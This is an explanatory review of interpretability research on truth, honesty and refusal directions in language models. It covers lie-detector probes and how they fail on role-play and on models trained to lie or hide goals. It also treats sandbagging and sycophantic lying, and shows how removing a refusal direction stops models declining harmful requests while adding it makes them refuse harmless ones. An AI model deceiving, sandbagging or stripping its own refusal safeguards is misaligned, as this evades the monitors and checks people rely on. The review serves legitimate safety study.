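Bürger and colleagues measured separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. On topics left out of the fitting, the AUROC for t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while for t_P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. When they averaged the true and the false activations separately within each set of statements, two dimensions accounted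 for over 60% of the remaining variance. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no prominent third dimension. They found a similar plane in five other models, from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families.

These figures describe averages. In the individual activations, the two dimensions account for only about 10% of the variance. After Bürger and colleagues removed both dimensions, true and false statements about cities were still separable, but the remaining difference didn't transfer to other topics. They claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions, and they didn't test whether changing either component changes what a model writes.

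Later work suggests that the answer depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 0.33, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. Consistent with this, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated versions between layers 4 and 10, but transferred well by the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a stage in the computation, not a general property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for cities and negated cities are opposite at first, then become orthogonal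 and finally align as the layers progress.

For simple factual statements, then, one direction may be enough if the experimenter chooses a late enough layer. Three other studies seem to point towards more dimensions, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear:

- *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports three directions at right angles that together encode truth and polarity (whether a statement is negated) for the city statements in Llama-2. One of the three separates affirmative from negated statements, which presumably leaves two for truth, as in Bürger and colleagues' account.
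- *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that separate directions for "is true" and "is false" aren't opposites. The effective number of dimensions they span is 1.73 or 1.93, depending on the probe, where 1 would mean a single line. But the probes sort statements into more than two classes, so each direction also has to exclude statements that are neither true nor false, and one would expect them to differ.
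- *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a single axis found without training a classifier with a full linear probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The axis reaches an AUROC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989. However, a linear probe also reads along one direction, so the gap could come from cancelling noise, as logistic regression does.

### Transfer in newer models

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise well, and Poulis and colleagues tested the limits of this. Their probes trained on single facts about cities transferred to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and". They transferred poorly to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Training on a simpler counting task with two cities didn't help, since that probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city lists. A probe trained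 on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but along a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on two-step calculations scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

The fitted direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement, the direction was almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone, at least in the early and middle layers. The question also improved transfer in some cases. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on simple facts without any instruction and 1.0 with one. Since a short question can change the direction for the same facts this much, a difference between two directions fitted under different prompts is weak evidence that they represent different concepts.

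Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one of these transferred well to the others, but none transferred to sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its original answer to a science question for the one the user prefers (AUROC about 0.55). They also prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements went against what the user expected. A probe trained on this data scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance.

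Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this to mean that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that training on one dataset tends to miss it. They also note that the joint probe could be a combination of narrower directions, and their steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B gives this second reading some support. They measured how far each direction raised the log probability of correct answers to factual questions relative to incorrect ones. Directions specific to one dataset raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the questions tested only factual knowledge, so the comparison favoured directions fitted to facts.

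They also compared chat models with their base models, which is the closest that work on truth comes to addressing what training does. Probes for definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70B base model but only 0.62 in the chat model. For the 8B models, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. Chat training apparently moved sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood in activation space. This shows that training can change how directions relate to one another, but it doesn't show that training shifts a model along one of them.

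### Lies and assumed characters

In most of these experiments, the model reads a statement that someone else wrote. For character directions, it matters more whether the same probes work on what the model itself says, especially when it is playing a part. Bürger and colleagues tested this with role-play scenarios, including one in which an estate agent has to sell a house with termites. Their classifier, trained only on simple factual statements, distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clear truthful replies with 94% accuracy. This transfer is impressive, but each scenario came in one version with an incentive to lie and one without. If most lies came from the first version, some of the accuracy could have come from detecting differences between the scenarios instead of the lies themselves.

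von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a study that Bürger also worked on, addressed this problem. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt and the prompt could no longer give the answer away. A truth probe validated on an ordinary assistant may therefore stop working when the model takes on another character.

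Lies are also harder to detect when a model has been trained to tell them. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lying, detection improved as models became more capable. But all the detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and contradict it, so success with prompted lies is poor evidence about lies that come from training. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models also reliably mislead without saying anything false, so a probe for falsehood has nothing to detect.

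## Honesty, found by contrasting instructions

Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on who makes it, but whether a speaker is honest depends on whether they say what they believe. Zou and colleagues apply this distinction to language models, calling a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods and honest if it asserts what it believes. If a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, it is honest but untruthful when it answers "Sydney". It is dishonest if it answers "Canberra" to mislead someone, even though that answer is true. Labels for true and false sentences are therefore not enough to find a direction for honesty. The experimenter also has to get the model to behave honestly on some occasions and dishonestly on others.

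In an approach they call representation engineering, Zou and colleagues look for directions that track high-level properties and use them to monitor or change a model, without first working out what individual neurons do. They distinguish concepts, such as truthfulness or utility, from functions, such as lying or seeking power. For a concept, they show the model a text, ask how much of the concept the text contains, and record the activation at the last token before the answer. For a function, they run the same request and response through the model twice, once with a prompt that calls for the function and once with a reference prompt that doesn't. They record activations at every token of the response, because the model has to keep performing the function as it writes.

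### Two instructions, one statement

For honesty, the method works as follows:

1. Take a true statement from the collection by Azaria and Mitchell.
2. Present it as the model's reply to the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world". Then present it again with "a dishonest person" in the instruction.
3. At a chosen layer, subtract the second activation from the first at each token of the statement, and scale every difference to the same length.
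4. Reverse the sign of every other difference and apply principal component analysis. The first component is the "reading vector".
5. Score a new activation by its dot product with this vector.

Reversing the signs matters because principal component analysis subtracts the average before measuring variation. Suppose four differences are (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1). The 3 is the part of the difference between the two instructions that stays the same across statements. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), would remove it and leave variation only in the second number. Reversing the signs of the second and fourth differences gives (3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). Their average is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing, and most of the variation is now in the first number.

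The analysis returns a line but doesn't determine which end is honest, so the experimenters use labels to choose the sign. Between 5 and 128 pairs usually suffice. The "honesty direction" is a set of vectors, one per layer.

The instruction is to play one of two people, so this was already a contrast between characters, two years before the work on persona directions. Templates for other functions in the same paper also contrast two people, such as a "highly moral" person with a "highly immoral" one, or "an ambitious, power-seeking" person with "a docile, power-aversive" one. Each character has only one or two traits. The power-seeking pair also differs in ambition and docility, so a direction fitted to it could reflect either of those.

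In the data for the honesty direction, the researchers supply every statement and all of them are true, so the model never tells a lie. The prompts differ in the role they assign the model, honest or dishonest. A true statement follows the instruction to be honest but violates the instruction to be dishonest, so the direction might reflect honesty, the assigned role, or whether the reply follows the prompt.

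### What the direction reads

On held-out examples, the reading vector identified which of the two instructions the model had received with over 90% accuracy. This shows that the role affects the activations in a consistent way, but not that the vector can distinguish lies from truths.

To test something closer to lying, Zou and colleagues dropped the instruction and gave Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, a chat model, scenarios with an incentive to lie. In one, the model has copied a friend's homework and says it would admit this to the teacher. In another, it has killed someone and says it would claim self-defence. The scores indicated markedly more dishonesty in the second case. But the second scenario also involves a killing and the police, and we can't rule out from two texts that the vector responds to those.

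They then built a lie detector by adding up the negated honesty scores over the 20 middle layers. It responded to deliberate falsehoods, misleading statements and hallucinations (false claims the model makes up without apparent intent). It also produced false alarms. In one scenario, a student with a D- has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and has to report a grade. The model said it would admit to the D-, but the detector fired on the words "say that I did better" in a sentence advising against lying. A similar indicator for immorality fired on "use the gun" in harmless text, and Zou and colleagues concede that it may not reliably track intent. This is a serious weakness for monitoring a model's character, because a model that warns people about misconduct could score like one that engages in it.

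The best-known reading result concerns the concept of truthfulness, not the function of honesty. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its hardest version, the model must pick the one correct answer from several. Standard scoring takes the model's most probable answer as its choice. Zou and colleagues instead asked the model to consider the truthfulness of each answer and picked the one whose activation scored highest. They also tried a simpler method, having the model rate each answer in words from "very low" to "very high". The ranges below cover three sets of examples used to find the direction. The smallest set had five examples, plus five more for choosing the layer and sign.

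| LLaMA-2-Chat model | Standard scoring | Rating in words | Read from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |
| Average | 32.3% | 47.2% | 56.8–60.7% |

The activations contain information that standard scoring misses. But asking the 70B model for a rating in words recovers almost three quarters of the gain from reading its activations, and asking the 13B model does about as well as reading its activations.

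Zou and colleagues infer that much of the gap is dishonesty, meaning that the model knowingly gives answers that differ from its own idea of the truth. The scores alone don't establish this, because standard scoring measures which wording is most probable, and a familiar misconception may be probable just because people often write it. A model can rank that wording first and still label it false when asked. This would count as lying only if ranking a wording first counts as asserting it.

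### What the direction controls

How accurately a direction reads a concept is a poor guide to how well it controls the model. In the utility comparison, the probe that read best barely steered. Labels weren't the deciding factor, because principal component analysis and k-means had substantial effects on reading, steering and removal even though Zou and colleagues ran them on unlabelled scenarios. Prompt Difference, the direction that could be removed without noticeable damage, was the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". It could presumably push the model towards happier text without being needed to judge who is better off.

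In the first demonstrations of control over honesty, Zou and colleagues subtracted or added the reading vector. The model normally names Everest as the highest mountain, but when they subtracted the vector, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. Adding the vector made it answer correctly even when the prompt told it to lie. They report success in all cases but don't give the number of trials.

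TruthfulQA provides a proper measurement. For this experiment the contrasting prompts were "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", with no mention of a person. Zou and colleagues compared four interventions, scoring the model's answers by probability as in the standard test:

| Intervention | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Difference between the two prompts at their last token | 33.7% | 38.8% |
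| Fixed reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector, recomputed for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained adapters | 42.3% | 47.5% |

A contrast vector is the difference between the model's activations when it runs the question it is answering under each of the two prompts. It is computed layer by layer, because a change to an early layer alters what later layers compute, and this takes more than three times the usual computation. The adapters avoid this extra computation. They are small matrices added to the model's attention weights and trained to reproduce the contrast vector's effect.

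The fixed vector, which is the same for every question, raises the 7B model's accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 16.9 for the contrast vector, which is specific to each question. In the 13B model the gains are 6.5 and 18.1. The fixed vector therefore gives about a fifth of the contrast vector's improvement in the 7B model and about a third in the 13B model.

Some of this shortfall could come from the data. The researchers extracted the fixed vector from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, to keep out information about TruthfulQA, whereas the contrast vector comes from the test question itself. But they also trained the adapters on Alpaca, and the adapters still raised the 7B model's score by 11.3 points. Adapters can change each input differently, which suggests that the fixed vector is weak partly because it makes the same change to every input.

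A plausible reason is that answering truthfully requires a model to favour a different answer to each question. A vector computed from a question about Everest can contain information about Everest, while a fixed vector can at most put the model into a more truthful mode, and the later layers must still compute what that implies for the question. If so, there is a shared component, as Du and colleagues found for sentiment, but most of the change from untruthful to truthful answers lies outside it. "Honesty has a direction" then summarises the reading result reasonably well but overstates the control result.

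### Power and morality in games

Zou and colleagues came closest to testing a general disposition when they used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that scores an agent's success, immoral acts and pursuit of power. The contrasting prompts told the model to play a "power-seeking and immoral" character or a "power-aversive and moral" one. The team tested the result on 30 games, so the character had to carry over to many situations unlike the training examples.

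Pushing towards the moral character lowered the 7B model's power score from 106.2 to 100.0 and its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5. In the 13B model, power fell from 105.4 to 99.9 and immorality from 96.6 to 92.4. The models did about as well in the games as before. Pushing the other way raised the 7B model's immorality score to 110.0 but had almost no effect on the 13B model. Its power score rose by 0.1 and its immorality score by 1.0.

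This is evidence that a contrast between two characters can change behavior across many situations, at least modestly. It is weaker evidence about directions, because the experiment used trained adapters rather than a fixed vector, and that difference mattered a great deal on TruthfulQA. Power-seeking and immorality also appeared together in the same prompt, so the experiment can't show whether each has its own direction.

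Reading directions for the corresponding concepts also worked, with 85.0% accuracy for morality and 72.5% for power. But Zou and colleagues found that directions from the role-playing prompts were better at tracking whether the model itself was inclined to act immorally or seek power. A direction for recognising immoral acts in a text is therefore a poor substitute for one that tracks the model's own inclinations, a limitation that sentiment shares as a precedent.

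### The honesty direction in newer models

The worry that the honesty direction tracks the instruction rather than the lie has turned out to be justified. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) took probes trained to tell honest from deceptive instructions and tested them on a model's own responses in a game. The probes didn't consistently rank lies above honest answers. In a control experiment with inserted replies that stated nothing the model could be lying about, such probes still separated the two instructions.

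Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt Zou and colleagues' honesty direction for three newer models and included it in their role-play tests. The tests use 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from *Harry Potter*. The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

| Test of the honesty direction | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
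|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the assistant, false ones from the character | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Both answers placed under the character's prompt | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Correct answer breaks a formatting rule, false one obeys it | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Correct answer contradicts the character's private belief | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Correct answer is the less probable one | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

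In the first row's test, the answer can be inferred from the prompt alone, so the apparent success doesn't show that the direction works. When both answers appear under the same prompt, the direction does fairly well on one model, is useless on another, and ranks most false answers above correct ones on the third.

The third row suggests why. In this test, the prompt might ask "What is 7+6?" and require an answer in square brackets, with "(13)" and "[11]" as the two candidates. "[11]" almost always scores as more honest on the direction. This is expected from how the direction was made, since a true statement follows the instruction to be honest and violates the instruction to be dishonest.

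Obedience can't be the whole explanation, though. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the ordinary assistant's prompt, where correct answers are also the obedient ones, the direction's score on Llama was only 0.60, compared with 0.82 under the characters' prompts. A pure measure of obedience would score higher under the assistant's prompt. The fourth row is also encouraging. Its prompts describe characters such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. On two of the three models, the correct answer always scored higher along the direction, so on those models the scores didn't simply reflect the character's beliefs.

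When Ying and colleagues used the same dishonest-person prompt to have a model pretend to be dishonest, truth probes that had worked on ordinary facts dropped to near chance. Assigning a character evidently changes the activations enough to disrupt probes for something other than character.

Better training data fixed much of the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols. Some of the prompts demanded a wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question whose answer is yes, and the researchers labelled each reply by whether it was correct. With both answers under the same character's prompt, this probe scored 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99 on the three models. It also scored almost perfectly on the tests in the last three rows of the table, but this is less informative because the researchers designed the training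 data to remove those confusions. The wizard was among the hardest characters, with a score of 0.69 on Gemma 3.

So a single direction can pick out falsehoods in role-play, but this one comes from labelled facts, like those in the previous section, rather than from a contrast between honest and dishonest roles. The definition of a lie used here also includes any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs, even if the character sincerely believes it. Von Klinski and colleagues chose that definition for safety reasons, since users see the same false claim either way.

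### Lies that come from training

Prompted characters are convenient to test, but a model that developers worry about would have learned to deceive during training. A linear probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), fitted to nearly the same contrast as the honesty direction, appeared to catch at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

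A probe of this type was among those that did much worse on Cooney's models trained to lie. One of these models had learned to assume that the user is female, for example by using feminine forms in French translations, and to deny believing this. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from a median of 0.85 for prompted lies to 0.52 for trained ones. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them. This makes the probe nearly useless as a monitor that has to raise an alarm, though the result is a partial success as a test of whether a direction exists.

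A second probe reads the activation after a follow-up question, "did you lie?", at the token where the model answers yes or no. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Comparing prompted and trained versions of the models with a hidden belief about gender helps to show whether a probe failed because of the kind of lie or because of the training. The first probe was already near chance on the prompted versions, so it apparently didn't generalise to this kind of lie. The follow-up probe reached 0.85 on them, which suggests that the training itself caused its drop.

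The most recent results are more favourable. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also asks a follow-up question, "Did you respond truthfully?", and trains separate probes on the activations of eight deceptive models. It compares a model's lies about its own hidden goal with its honest denials of goals it doesn't have. This is a good control because the model denies something in both cases. Four kinds of probe had median AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.91. All four did worst on a model that deliberately underperforms at mathematics, scoring 0.60 to 0.64.

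In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), adding a follow-up question before applying a detector improved the detector's scores on some datasets for Llama models but lowered them for Qwen models. This fits the earlier finding that a short question can change which direction separates true from false.

Evidence that such directions affect behaviour has also held up in at least one newer model. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used a deception probe's weights as a steering vector in QwQ-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Steering with this vector during generation could substantially raise or lower how often the model answered dishonestly. The probes also detected deception after fine-tuning, when no prompt asked for it. This is a stronger result than the one for the utility probe.

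Even a perfect honesty direction would miss some bad characters. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a liar, a model that knows it is lying, with a fanatic, a model that believes its harmful view. The probes caught the liar 96–100% of the time but missed the fanatic. The fanatic is honest by Zou and colleagues' definition because it says what it believes, so detecting malice requires a separate direction.

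## Refusal, tested by adding and removing one direction

Refusals are easier to detect than lies because they are visible in the reply and don't require any idea of what the model believes. An experimenter can therefore change a direction, let the model answer freely and count how often it refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* with 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Theirs is the strongest causal result among the earlier studies, although later work has qualified the claim that a single direction mediates refusal.

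### The two-way test

For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many places in the network. Each difference was a candidate vector. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing little else, then tested it on new instructions.

Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B normally lists three benefits of yoga for physical health when asked, but with the direction added it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list some present continuous verbs, describing this as illegal and unethical.

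The two halves of the test support each other. Removal takes away only what the requests produced, and it stops the model from refusing, so addition is less likely to work through a mechanism that ordinary requests never activate. The usual worry about removal is that it damages the model generally, but such damage wouldn't explain why adding the same vector makes the model refuse questions about yoga.

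The refusal result is more complete than any of the earlier ones. In 13 models, with one vector per model, adding the vector caused refusals in free text and removing it suppressed them. The interventions on sentiment and truth mostly changed which word or label the model gave a higher probability, and the fixed honesty vector had only a small effect on TruthfulQA.

This made the design a natural standard for later causal claims. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used it to define a refusal direction. Adding more of the direction must make refusal steadily more likely. Removing it must make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. These conditions aren't specific to refusal, so researchers can apply them to any trait they can score reliably. Malice is harder to score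 than refusal, which usually comes with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Even for refusal, Arditi and colleagues also needed another model to judge whether replies were harmful. When they removed the direction and asked a model for proof that the Earth is flat, it used no refusal phrase but still corrected the user.

### What removal left unchanged

To check whether removing the direction damaged the models' general abilities, they ran standard benchmarks with and without it. MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge, ARC tests school science, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The table shows the change in each score after removal, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

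| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Most changes in the first three columns are too small to distinguish from noise. Among the smaller models, the clearest exception is Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by as much as 5.9 points in Yi 6B.

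Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. One question asks why the government lies about the "truth" that UFOs are alien ships. Llama-3 8B normally rejects the premise. With the refusal direction removed, it answered that there was no definitive proof but suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth. The direction may therefore help the model reject false premises as well as decline requests.

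Part of the loss also depends on which vector is removed. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised new refusal directions to have few side effects. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7. Across the seven models they tested, the loss was on average 40% smaller with the optimised direction.

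The results most relevant to character come from a few preliminary experiments on one model, Llama-3 8B. Arditi and colleagues compared its replies to a random sample of harmless instructions with and without the direction. The replies were nearly indistinguishable, and many were identical. With the direction removed, the model could still repeat a standard refusal when asked, so removal hadn't just blocked certain phrases. When they asked which of five requests it would accept, it gave the same answers as before removal, although its reasons no longer made sense. They concluded that removal doesn't seem to change the model's chat personality or its behaviour outside refusal.

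This counts against reading the refusal direction as a character direction. If refusal were one expression of a broader disposition, such as concern for other people, we would expect removing the direction to change other behavior too. But the check was weak, because a request to name five foods native to Mexico gives a model little opportunity to show malice, and nobody scored the replies for personality. Questions about the model's values, or what it would do with power, would be more informative.

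### Refusal or harm

Arditi and colleagues call their paper an existence proof. They warn that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models, and that they chose the vector using heuristics. The choice matters because Wollschläger and colleagues found that, in many models, most candidate vectors had excessive side effects. Passing the two-way test therefore shows that an effective direction exists, but any one difference in means may not be that direction.

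The third limit is that it is unclear what the vector represents. The name "refusal direction" describes what it does, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent harm or danger, or have no simple interpretation. The vector may have produced the yoga reply by making the model treat yoga as dangerous, or by making it decline and then give the usual excuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish these readings in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is about finance. The activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at an earlier point in the prompt, and mainly by whether the model refused it at a later point. The difference in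 means gave a harmfulness direction at the earlier point and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama-2, the average cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Since refusal counts would hardly distinguish the two directions in Llama-3, Zhao and colleagues devised a task in which the directions should have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

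| Request | Intervention | Usual answer | Answer after a strong enough change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Certainly | Certainly |

The general tendency in the table suggests that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mostly affects whether it declines. "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction may partly make negative replies more likely, which would make it even less like a judgement about danger. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and leave open whether their findings hold for larger models.

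The same ambiguity can arise with character directions. A vector that makes a model write malicious replies might represent malice, or it might represent something that usually leads to malicious replies, such as a belief that the user wants them. An experimenter can't tell which by counting malicious replies, and needs a test in which the two would lead to different behaviour, like the question about harm.

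### What training changed

Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with their base models and found little difference in where activations lay along the refusal direction. This suggests that fine-tuning did not change refusal by moving activations along that direction. The base models' activations already had a high cosine with the corresponding chat model's refusal direction on harmful instructions and a low one on harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues infer that safety training reused an existing representation.

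They say base models do not refuse harmful requests. That may be too strong, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found substantial refusal in base models. The comparison still suggests that safety training mostly changed how later layers use the direction.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to accept harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their activations for these requests still grouped with those for harmful requests almost as strongly as before the training. The researchers also report similar results for the refusal representation.

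Refusal is therefore a poor precedent for the claim that training moves a model along a direction. In both cases, behaviour changed while the measured representation stayed much the same. The refusal results give little reason to expect that fine-tuning on insecure code shifts activations along a malice direction, so evidence that it does would be a separate finding.

Zhao and colleagues also conjecture that emergent misalignment may arise because fine-tuning often acts on a refusal representation that different kinds of harm share, so that accepting one kind of harmful request makes the model accept others. The conjecture does not fit well with their finding that the refusal representation hardly changed. It also concerns what a model will agree to do, whereas a malicious character would volunteer harmful suggestions.

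### Many directions, one decision

Passing the two-way test doesn't make a direction unique. Wollschläger and colleagues started from random vectors and optimised them to satisfy both parts of their definition. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, in the form of cones. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the vectors b are at right angles to one another, none of the coefficients λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions, this is a quarter of a plane. The restriction on the coefficients matters, because a negative one would push the model away from refusal.

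They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it. As they added dimensions, more of these directions had only a weak effect on refusal, and in Gemma 2 2B the results worsened markedly beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models appeared to support more dimensions, possibly because their activations are longer (5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

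So there is more than one refusal direction, but the decision to refuse may still depend on only one quantity. For example, suppose a harmless request has the activation (0, 0), a harmful one has (3, 3), and the later layers refuse whenever the two numbers add up to more than 4.

| Request and intervention | Activation | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unchanged | (3, 3) | 6 | Refuses |
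| Harmful, first direction removed | (0, 3) | 3 | Answers |
| Harmful, second direction removed | (3, 0) | 3 | Answers |
| Harmless, unchanged | (0, 0) | 0 | Answers |
| Harmless, 5 units of the first direction added | (5, 0) | 5 | Refuses |
| Harmless, 5 units of the second direction added | (0, 5) | 5 | Refuses |

Both directions pass the two-way test even though they are at right angles, and so does every direction between them. This model has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions, yet a single number determines whether it refuses. Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal. In the example, each direction is necessary for refusing the harmful request and sufficient to cause a refusal, but neither is the only direction with both properties.

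Wollschläger and colleagues argue that refusal also involves several independent mechanisms. They found that perpendicular refusal directions aren't necessarily independent, because removing one could weaken the other in later layers, which compute new values from the altered activation. They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer examined.

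They found several directions that approximately met this criterion and still affected refusal. Each further direction tended to have a weaker effect, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. Removing several differences in means from different layers didn't increase the effect by a similar amount. This suggests that the independent directions contribute differently to refusal.

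Removing several directions could still work better than removing one even if the model adds up several sources of evidence to make a single decision. In the example, the model would still refuse a harmful request at (6, 5) after the removal of either direction, because the sum would be 5 or 6. Removing both would bring the sum to 0. Another limitation is that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which they had produced using the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

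Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, distinguish the number of directions that can control a behaviour from the number needed to control it. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to control a behaviour reliably. Control should improve as dimensions are added up to that number, then level off. For refusals that come from safety training, they found that one dimension is enough and that several distinct directions give comparable control. They also studied refusal in general contexts and conclude that its geometry depends heavily on context and can be much more complex than one direction.

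### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model may not comply with a request for reasons other than harm. It may lack necessary information, be unable to do what the user asks, or receive a question that treats it as a person, such as "Why did you hit me?". Joad and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of noncompliance in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had an average cosine of at least 0.95, so sampling variation can't explain the differences between categories.

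The refusal directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities. Zhao and colleagues had found greater similarity between refusal directions. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with those for other kinds of harm. The studies used different models and data, but their results probably also differ because all of Zhao and colleagues' categories were kinds of harm.

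When Joad and colleagues added the 11 directions, the effects were similar even though the directions had different orientations. They used 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the model normally refused half of each set. In Gemma, adding any of the directions raised refusals to 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of the harmless ones. The directions thus acted as one general control for refusal and did not make the model better at telling the two sets apart.

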